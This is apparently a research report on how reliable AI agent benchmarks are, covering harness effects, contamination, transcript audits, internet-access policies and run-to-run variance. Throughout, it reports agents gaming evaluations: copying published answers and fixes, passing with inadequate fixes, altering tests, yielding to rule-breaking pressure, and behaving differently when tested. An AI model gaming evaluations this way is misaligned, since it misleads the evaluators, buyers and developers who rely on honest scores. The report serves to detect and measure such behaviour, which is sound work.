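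Testing every combination of model, harness and benchmark would not be enough to establish a reliable ranking if there were few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety benchmarks, testing five models in four harnesses on four benchmarks, with no combinations missing. The reliability of the combined ranking was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The paper reasonably concludes that its data can't show whether a single combined safety score is reliable enough to guide deployment decisions.

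### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued from their three-by-three experiment that the harness often matters more than the model. The reanalysis supports this claim on some benchmarks but not on others, and the result also depends on how "matters" is defined.

Across the whole leaderboard, the average differences in score among harnesses are about as large as those among models. The estimated standard deviation is 0.79 for harnesses and 0.78 for models, and Hardy and colleagues estimate a roughly 50% probability that the harness figure is larger. The harness estimate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for models.

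On individual benchmarks, whether harnesses or models account for more of the variance often depends on the statistical method. In the Bayesian estimates, harnesses account for more on eight of the nine benchmarks. In the non-Bayesian estimates, models account for more on five and harnesses on two, and both are estimated at zero on the other two. The two methods give the same result on only three benchmarks. Harnesses account for more on ScienceAgentBench and τ-bench, and models account for more on SciCode, though by a tiny margin in the Bayesian estimates.

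If "matters" means changing the order of the models, the relevant comparison is between H (differences between models that depend on the harness) and M (lasting differences between models). With one harness and unlimited tasks, reliability falls below 0.5 exactly when H is larger than M. By the central estimates, H is larger on Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA and USACO, but not on the other five benchmarks. The claim therefore looks strong for web and research tasks and weak for CORE-Bench Hard, where M is several times as large as H.

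The harness may have its greatest influence on individual tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. Two harnesses can therefore have similar average scores while solving quite different tasks. A company that needs an agent for a narrow set of tasks could get much worse results if it chooses a harness by its average score.

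### Pooling benchmarks

A ranking can also combine several benchmarks, if the claim is about agent work in general. Reliability then has to account for models that do well on one benchmark and badly on others. Leaving out the noise from individual tasks, the formula becomes

R = M / (M + B/b + H/h + C/(b × h))

where b is the number of benchmarks, B is the variance from models suiting different benchmarks, and C is the variance from pairings of model and harness that suit particular benchmarks. The estimates for the whole leaderboard are about 0.61 for M, 0.27 for B, 0.13 for H and 0.30 for C.

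These values give a reliability of just over 0.46 with one harness and one benchmark, and 0.76 with nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues, who include the noise from individual tasks, project an increase from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same total number of tasks.

With nine benchmarks, most of the remaining noise comes from H. On these estimates, adding any number of benchmarks in the same harness would raise reliability to at most 0.82, while running the existing nine in a second harness would raise it to nearly 0.85. This advantage is uncertain because plausible values of H range from almost zero to nearly three times the estimate.

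Pooling could also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would give a reliability of about 0.71. A sample of about that size is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to identify the best model. When they drew random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark, the average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.93, but models moved about four places on average and the top model changed in about one draw in six.

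Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of the models' ability against results on four benchmarks outside the leaderboard. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.79 with the outside results, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. The correlation improved on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four improvements was statistically conclusive.

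The Harbor Index, a second dataset, has 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, with results for nine models and four harnesses in 18 pairings. Hardy and colleagues used the 13 benchmarks with at least three tasks and again found that spreading tasks over more benchmarks helped. But the estimated reliability fell when they required four or five tasks per benchmark, so the support is modest.

Adding a benchmark won't help much unless it separates the models well. When Hardy and colleagues removed each of the nine benchmarks in turn, pooled reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, because it separates the models better than the others do. A benchmark that nearly every model fails adds cost but little information.

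Pooling also changes what the ranking measures. Kapoor and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.46 between pairs of benchmarks, but only 0.07 between AssistantBench, which tests web research, and CORE-Bench Hard. A pooled ranking is useful for claims about agent tasks in general. Someone who needs a web assistant would learn more from web benchmarks, even though these rank models less reliably.

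### Reliable rankings of the wrong thing

A leaderboard can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. If a new harness adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but a model that scored 45% now passes a 50% threshold. Hardy and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability of the scores separately. It was lower than the reliability of the ranking on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. Rules that depend on whether a model scores above a fixed level need this stricter kind of reliability, which the leaderboard doesn't provide.

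Reliability also doesn't show that a ranking reflects the ability in its title, as Hardy and colleagues acknowledge. Their data may contain an example. Kapoor and colleagues found that the few-shot harness for τ-bench's airline tasks, included in the benchmark's official code, gave models worked examples from the test itself, and they discarded every result from it. Hardy and colleagues include this harness in their list for τ-bench. If the discarded runs are in their data, any steady advantage from the leaked examples counts as signal in the agents' reliability of 0.944, because the formula treats every lasting difference between harnesses as real.

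## What transcripts show about information access and rules

Score statistics can't distinguish a stable ability from the effect of a persistent leak, such as worked examples taken from the test. Finding such a leak requires reading the transcripts to check what information was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should analyze agents' logs for every important benchmark. They argue that better benchmarks wouldn't make this unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks. They also argue that results alone aren't enough, because a benchmark should predict how an agent will do elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in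 the environment. This second argument is less persuasive when a buyer's agents will have the same access as the agents in the test, as with the published sorting network.

There is also the practical objection that language models, which now do most of the reading, make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, which seems plausible. The accuracy required depends on the purpose of the reading. To show that agents sometimes delete a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, and the main danger is missing them. To estimate how much a shortcut raised a score, evaluators need to keep both missed cases and false alarms low.

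### The CAISI review of late 2025

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, published the results of a search for cheating in its old transcripts. The overview, by Hamin and Edelman (2025), defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. An agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong. In *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* (2025), CAISI explains that only the evaluator's intent matters for measurement.

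In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models reviewed each transcript. Each model received the run's score, the intended solution, and a list of known shortcuts for the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The models rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if the average was at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

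| Benchmark | What was within reach | Passes obtained this way | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 security challenges) | Published answers and walkthroughs | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Newer versions of the code, with the fix | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests that accept an inadequate fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Credit for the right effect from the wrong cause | Several cases across five models | 4.8% |

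CVE-Bench asks an agent to use a specified software vulnerability to produce some effect on a server. The grader checked only for the effect, so agents could pass without using the vulnerability.

The last column pools all the models that CAISI tested, so it doesn't show how unevenly the cases were spread among them. Five models attempted each SWE-bench Verified task once. The five inadequate fixes made up 0.2% of those runs, but they all came from o4-mini and added one percentage point to its score, which could easily decide the order of two similar models.

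Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Agents also altered the tests on some SWE-bench Verified tasks, but this did not raise their scores because the scoring system restores the tests before grading. The low success rates therefore partly reflect evaluators' precautions and are only weak evidence that the models avoided shortcuts.

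These counts are lower bounds because the readers may have missed cases. The transcripts come from models from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI collected them for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts differ between benchmarks.

CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), CAISI learned that other evaluators ran the benchmark without internet access only when it read transcripts they had posted. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting, so two scores on the same benchmark could come from agents with access to very different information. In CAISI's runs, internet access raised o3's score by at least two tasks and had no detectable effect on the other four models' scores, but the effect was much larger for some later models.

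CAISI has since contributed its methods to a joint guide with the UK AI Security Institute and others, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), uses Cybench as its worked example and treats reading transcripts as quality control on the evaluation.

### Rules that agents can read differently

The review also exposed faults in CAISI's own instructions. They omitted rules against looking up Cybench answers online and against using vulnerabilities other than the specified one on CVE-Bench. Another rule was too broad because it barred agents from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the target program's source code, as human researchers often do.

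CAISI rewrote this rule to permit the source code but forbid published analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attack code. It added a rule that producing the effect by any other means counts as a failure, and it put rules in labeled blocks, separate from hints and suggestions. With the new wording, the models auditing the transcripts also raised fewer false alarms.

Unclear rules are a problem for measurement because agents interpret them differently. Suppose two agents can each solve 60% of a set of tasks unaided. Answers to half the tasks are online, and these tasks are as hard as the rest. The instructions tell agents to use "the information provided". Agent A takes this as a ban on searching, but Agent B doesn't and copies any answer it finds. B then passes all the tasks with online answers and 60% of the others.

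| What evaluators do with a copied answer | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a pass | 60% | 80% |
| Count it as a failure | 60% | 30% |
| Leave the run out | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, A loses 20 points for reading the rule strictly. Counting copied answers as failures removes that penalty but puts A 30 points ahead, because B also copied answers to tasks it could have solved. Both rows measure obedience as well as ability. Only the last row isolates ability, and only because the two halves are equally hard.

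CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and automatically failing those runs when violations are common. The two methods measure different things. If the rule was clear, failing B's runs supports a claim about how well B does the work within the rules, which is often what an employer wants to know, but not the claim that B is half as capable as A.

The Terminal-Bench team (2026) scores a run as zero on its leaderboard if it relied on a solution from the internet. Entrants must submit a transcript for every passing run, and a judge model reads the transcripts. Entrants can challenge a finding, and the team promised to publish the judge so that they could check their own runs before submitting them.

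Agents with similar scores can also differ in how well they follow rules. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two solved a similar share of tasks in all five attempts. A company that looked only at the leaderboard could easily miss that difference, and its real customers might press harder or more often than the simulated ones.

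The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it tested for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to break the rules at least sometimes. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that frontier models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested. Good behavior in a test may therefore be an unreliable guide to behavior elsewhere.

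### When the harness supplies the solution

Sometimes the entrant's software supplies the answer, and the model does nothing to find it. The Terminal-Bench team described several such cases. OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. Another agent, Pilot, included each task's tests in its set-up. Its developer, QuantFlow, called this an accident. The team removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

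The team gives a run zero if the model finds an answer during it, but disqualifies the whole submission if the entrant gives its agent task-specific information. ForgeCode's entry fell between these cases. Its agent begins each task by preparing a file of notes for itself, and in several runs the file included a solution from the internet. The team changed the scores for those runs to zero and kept the entry.

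Who put solutions in the harness matters less for comparing models than for assigning blame. A score that depends on those solutions is almost no evidence of what the model can do, and it could mislead even the model's own developer.

A transcript shows help from the harness only if it records everything the harness put into the model's context. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want logs to include the harness's prompts and settings as well as the agent's steps. If a log begins with the model's first reply, it omits any solution the harness inserted earlier, and the model seems to have worked out the answer unaided. Entrants who write their own harnesses usually produce their own logs too, so leaderboard operators who rely on those logs have to check that they are complete.

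### Three levels of search-time contamination

Research agents, which answer questions by searching the web, can encounter a benchmark's questions and answers during the test itself. This is search-time contamination, and it can affect a model that never saw the benchmark in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separate it into three levels:

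- Metadata leakage: the search results include links to sites that host the benchmark or to exam-preparation sites. The agent may not have opened them.
- Question leakage: a page the agent retrieves contains the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- Answer leakage: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

One method detects metadata by matching web addresses against a list of patterns. To measure question leakage, it finds the longest run of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question. A language model then judges whether the page also gives the answer. On Medbullets, a set of medical questions, this judge found 83% of the answer leaks that people had found and raised no false alarms. On the larger MedQA set, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it reported, but nobody measured how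 many it had missed.

The main experiment ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions. The table combines the published counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata in search results | Answer on a retrieved page | Accuracy without metadata | Accuracy with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
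| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 74.4% | 80.0% |

Metadata alone is a poor sign of inflated scores. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where metadata appeared. One likely reason is that hard questions lead to more searches, which make benchmark sites more likely to turn up. An audit that only counts visits to dataset sites could therefore flag many runs in which the agent gained nothing.

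Answer leakage has a much clearer effect on accuracy than question leakage. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time when it retrieved a page with the answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted an agent that had not yet given an answer as wrong. Question leakage had mixed effects on accuracy, but on most of the benchmarks it made a later answer leak more likely.

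Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's overall accuracy of 24.8% and its accuracy of 20.8% on questions with no metadata leak. But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions, which amounts to two percentage points. The other two points would have to come from metadata or question leakage, which didn't reliably help on the other benchmarks. A difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions is at least as likely an explanation.

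MedMCQA gives a better estimate of how leaked answers affect accuracy because the agent retrieved about 500 of them. Leaving those questions out would lower its accuracy from 87% to about 85%. This estimate assumes that the questions with leaked answers were as hard as the rest. The detector probably missed some leaks, so the true effect could be larger.

The results for Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, show that frequent leaks can have little effect on a score. The agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was 99% with web search and 97% without, so search added only two points. A model that already knows the material gains little from seeing the answers. On a harder benchmark, the same rate of leakage could have made most of the score meaningless.

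### From exposure to credit in 2,385 transcripts

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks using their distinction between what a protocol exposes, what an agent exploits and whether the score is misleading. Their audit tool, HackDetect, first uses the benchmark's specification to determine what the agent was supposed to have access to. It then flags suspicious events, such as the agent opening a file that should have been hidden. A language model judges these events one at a time. It can read parts of the stored run but cannot rerun or regrade anything.

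A finding generally has to show that the agent used the exposed information and that the grader gave credit for that use, so a copied answer that earned no credit doesn't count. The exception is a fault entirely within the grader, as when an agent on WildClawBench got full marks without writing the required summary. Each finding must cite specific records, and the tool rejects it if those records don't exist.

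To test the tool, people labeled 53 transcripts from Frontier Science, the benchmark of scientific research tasks, and judged that the agent had copied from a source in 38 of them. The tool flagged 29 of those 38 (a recall of 0.76), and 29 of its 31 flags were correct (a precision of 0.94). On 21 transcripts from MLS-Bench, another research benchmark, the tool's results matched the human labels every time, including on runs where the agent had opened a hidden file without using it.

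The tool flagged 331 of 494 Frontier Science transcripts, or 67.0%. Shao and colleagues selected these 494 from 960 runs by two models because they had passed, so 67.0% is a share of successful runs. The flagged transcripts make up about 34% of all runs. Because the tool misses more cases than it wrongly flags, the true share of successful runs is probably higher than 67.0%, perhaps around 80%, but 53 labeled transcripts are too few to estimate it precisely.

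In the published figures, GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its runs and Kimi K2.6 passed 44%. If every flagged pass counted as a failure, these scores would fall to about 21% and 13%. That correction is too harsh, because a model that copied an answer might have been able to derive it. GPT-5.5 scores higher either way, but there is little support for a claim that it can do more than half of these tasks by its own reasoning.

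The estimated drop of 0.447 in Frontier Science scores without the source paper is less certain than these counts because the runs may have differed in other ways. Shao and colleagues could calculate such a gap for only five cases in all the material they examined, and the gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. They could use only cases that had a comparison score, so the range shows how large the inflation can be but not its typical size.

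The audit also does not show how common shortcuts are in agent benchmarks generally. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 flagged transcripts. The tool flagged about 5% of the other 1,891 transcripts, and on five sets it flagged none. The samples from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench contained only transcripts that already looked suspicious. The 21.7% rate for SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is the share of suspicious transcripts that the tool confirmed, and the share among all runs may be far lower.

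### How much of a score depends on access

Counting copied answers doesn't show how many of those tasks an agent would have failed without copying. Running the same model with and without access to the answers gives a better estimate, and several teams have done this for software tasks whose fixes are already public.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a model called Composer 2.5, audited Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs had retrieved the existing fix, either from the web or from the project's stored history. When Cursor removed that history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

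Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points in Opus 4.8's original score (63%), but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. The original score overstated the model's ability by an important amount, but scoring every retrieved fix as a failure would have understated it by much more.

Other repairs to the same benchmark give similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the published solution on 351 tasks it solved. With the host of the code blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and failed about a third. The paper also cites a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 new passes give a rough idea of how many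 results change just from running the agent again, and that number is far too small to explain the 186 new failures.

The effect varied widely across models. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro under Cursor's restrictions, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. The restrictions changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% with restrictions. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but this result is easier to trust because the stricter test hurt its own model. The gaps also depended on the prompt. The model tried to find existing fixes more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

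In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, an evaluation company, followed the behavior across generations of models, examining 3,810 passing runs from five sets of benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the intended ability. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the transcript shows what the agent exploited, that it did so knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. On MCP Atlas, for example, an agent got full credit for an answer with claims that didn't appear in the page it had fetched. The pass was unearned but not a violation, because nothing showed that the agent was exploiting the grader.

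| Model | Tasks passed and compared on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Luo, Luu and colleagues caution against concluding that models became steadily worse behaved and then much better, because they used existing runs in which the agents didn't all have the same access to project histories or the internet. A model with access to neither would have a clean record. The set of tasks also changes, because the audit covers only passes. If a model stops copying an answer and then fails the task, that task drops out of the calculation. This explains little of the fall for Fable 5.1, however, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

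The labels involve judgment. Two of the paper's authors independently read 39 transcripts and agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate. They would often have agreed by chance, because one label was far more common than the other in this sample. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The automated judges agreed with them on all 31 transcripts where the two fully agreed. The large differences in the table are unlikely to come from labeling errors, but a difference of a few points could.

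### Choosing an internet-access policy

When an agent has unrestricted internet access, its score is evidence that it can produce the result using whatever was online that day. A buyer whose staff would also search the web may want to measure this ability. If the task has a published solution, the score gives little evidence that the agent could solve a new problem. The score is also hard to reproduce, because pages change and new copies of benchmarks keep appearing.

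Blocking particular sites often leaves the same information available elsewhere. In a robot-modeling task that Luo, Luu and colleagues repaired, three models had obtained the same public description from different places. Blocking by address would have required listing every copy, so the team cut off external access altogether. In three new attempts per model, Fable 5 passed once and every other attempt failed. The task was still possible, but the original passes were very weak evidence of whether an agent could do it.

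An allowlist lets agents reach only the sites that evaluators have approved. It suits tasks that need outside material. CAISI observed agents consulting software documentation and a database of factored numbers during security challenges, and considered both legitimate. It decided to let agents in its cybersecurity tests install software and visit approved sites, and to run its coding tests offline. A score from a test with an allowlist supports a claim about what an agent can do with the approved resources, provided that evaluators publish the list.

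Even a short allowlist can include a site that contains the answer. Cursor's restricted runs allowed access to package registries, which distribute software components. CAISI had found that a registry can also hold a newer version of the program the agent is supposed to fix. Cursor described its control as a best effort, and some of the remaining scores may still include retrieved fixes.

A frozen collection of documents, like AstaBench's date-restricted papers, gives every agent the same material and lets evaluators repeat the test later. Wang and colleagues recommend a shared collection so that agents differ only in their model or the way they reason. A score shows how well an agent finds and uses evidence in that collection, but not how well it would handle the misleading pages and broken sites of the open web.

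A curated collection can still contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions but had a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Removing those articles could also remove evidence that a careful researcher would use. The benchmark's designer has to decide whether its scores are meant to show that an agent can find a study's conclusion or that it can infer the conclusion from other evidence.

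Offline runs come closest to testing whether an agent can work out a solution itself. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, an agent can contact only the service that runs its model. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 of those runs downloaded the project the agent was supposed to fix. Restricting the network prevented these contacts and downloads. The researchers also disabled search tools that run outside the agent's container, which blocking the container's network would not have stopped.

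Such a score still doesn't prove that the agent derived its solution. The projects and their fixes are older than the models, so a model may remember a fix from training. The container can also include the answer. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer in a configuration file. In a task that Luo, Luu and colleagues repaired, the first repair removed the hidden test from the project's history but left a readable copy elsewhere. Repeating the original shortcut suggested that the repair had worked. The copy came to light only in seven new runs where agents were free to look elsewhere, when an agent read it in one of them.

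Testing agents offline can also create difficulties that a working programmer wouldn't face. Some agents in SWE-Bench Pro V2 couldn't download a component they needed and worked around this by making changes outside their submitted code. These solutions passed in the agent's own container but failed when Dan and colleagues graded the submitted code in a clean one. The stricter grading was correct, but some of those agents might have written a proper solution if they could have installed the component.

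For benchmarks that draw on public code, testing each agent both online and offline would be more useful to buyers and researchers than testing in either setting alone. The difference in scores would show roughly how much performance depends on internet access, though it would also include the benefit of legitimate uses such as reading documentation. Testing in both settings would double the cost.

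Benchmarks that use live services, such as MCP-Universe, can't run offline because the services are part of the task. Their publishers can still state which other sites agents could reach and release the transcripts. That makes it possible to correct scores later. For example, when SWE-bench users discovered that project histories contained future fixes, they could check the leaderboard's published transcripts to assess which earlier results were affected.

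## Whether scores survive repeat runs and regrading

Other people can use a stored transcript to check what an agent did in one run, but not to find out what it would have done in a second. When a repeat run gets a different score, the agent may have behaved differently, the environment may have changed (as when the bus company corrected its table), or the grader may have judged the same work differently. A score that stays the same can still be wrong if the grader makes the same mistake on every run.

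A score may change between runs because of the agent, the environment or the grader, and each needs its own test. Evaluators check the agent by running it again in an unchanged environment, and check the environment by rerunning a solution that worked before. Grading one transcript several times shows whether the grader is consistent, but only an independent reading of the transcript can show whether the grader's verdict is right. Some published rerun figures do not separate these sources of variation.

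### Running the same agent again

Suppose an agent succeeds at the bus task on 70% of independent attempts. A single run gives it either 100% or 0%. The chance that it passes three times in a row is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34%, while the chance that it passes at least once in three attempts is 97%. A programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works may care most about the 97%. A bus company that acts on every answer should care more about the 34%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the standard names for these measures: pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

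Evaluators can estimate an agent's chance of passing one task three times in a row by cubing its success rate on that task, but they can't do this with a benchmark average. An agent that averages 70% might always solve the same seven tasks out of ten and never the other three. It would then pass 70% of the tasks three times in a row, rather than the 34% that cubing the average gives. Evaluators therefore have to measure repeated success directly.

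Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination of three openly available models, two harnesses and two settings ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The last column of the table shows what the multiplication would predict if every task were equally hard.

| Agent | Average single run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Predicted five in five |
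|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

Both agents are far more consistent than predicted because they solve some tasks almost every time. But DeepSWE-preview solved more than half the tasks at least once in five attempts and fewer than a sixth in all five, so its single-run score of about a third is a poor estimate of either share.

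Total scores varied less than results on individual tasks. Depending on the agent and setting, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. With that much noise, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap. A two-point lead based on one run of each agent is weak evidence that the leader is better, even on the same 500 tasks.

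Evaluators sometimes try to remove this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word), but that didn't work here. The software that runs large models groups requests and rounds numbers in ways that vary, so the most likely next word can change. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. The zero setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the nano-agent harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

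Long tasks give these early differences more time to grow. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 over repeated runs, even though the benchmark reset the software to the same state before each run.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring consistency separately from success. Their outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs the agent passes. It equals 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails, 0 for one that passes half the time, and 0.16 for one that passes 70% of the time. With only five runs, that last agent would average about 0.33, because a short series can look consistent by luck. Comparisons therefore need the same number of runs for each agent.

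Researchers also measure whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. Across 15 models released over two years and tested on two benchmarks, accuracy improved much faster than a combined score for consistency, robustness to changed conditions and awareness of likely failure. Consistency makes up only a third of that score, so the score can't show by itself how much less accuracy now varies from run to run.

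### Memory, processors and time limits

Before attributing a changed score to the agent, evaluators need to know that it had the same computing resources in each run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory recommended for the task, while the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 percentage points higher without a cap, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

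Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely rose, since most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages, which under tight limits used up the memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed no packages.

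A buyer may have large or small machines, so neither limit is the correct one. But if a leaderboard doesn't report its limits, readers can't tell whether an agent was better or just had more memory. Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory a container is guaranteed and the higher level at which the system stops it. It also suggests being sceptical of leads under three points until the set-ups match. Extra memory makes less difference on lighter tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

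Time limits can have a larger effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI models in the company's Codex harness and in Terminus-2, a harness made for Terminal-Bench. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five. A harness comparison under tight time limits may therefore mostly measure speed, which is also a reason for caution about harness effects in other experiments.

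Scores may vary even between runs on identical machines, because most agents call a model that runs elsewhere. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but the company didn't measure the effect. Spreading runs over several days would average out some of this variation.

### Environments that drift

A task drifts when something outside it changes after release. Suppose a task's setup installs the newest version of a software package. A year later, the package's developers remove a function the task depends on. The official solution now fails, and so does any agent that solves the task the same way, although nobody has edited the benchmark.

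People and language models checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 extensively before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair, and 12 of those had drifted. Others had limits too tight for the official solution, or graders that enforced rules missing from the instructions.

The team then tested 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 and no agent moving more than three places. Five tasks whose instructions didn't match their graders accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, so most of the change didn't come from drift.

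Rerunning the official solution at regular intervals is an easy way to detect drift, and it worked better than asking language models to find it. However, it misses changes that make a task easier, because the official solution still passes if a new package version does half the agent's work or someone publishes the answer online.

Repairing a benchmark can also make scores reported under its name less comparable. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes updating old packages in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and adding retries, because outside services limited how many requests the team could send when it ran many tasks at once. The changes were sensible, but the resulting scores come from a slightly different test than the public leaderboard's.

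Benchmark authors can store a package, but they can't stop the owner of a live server from renaming a tool or rewriting the description that the model reads. Websites also change, as they did on OSWorld's Chrome tasks, or start blocking automated visitors. In the bus task, any of these changes could make an agent fail even if the departures stayed the same.

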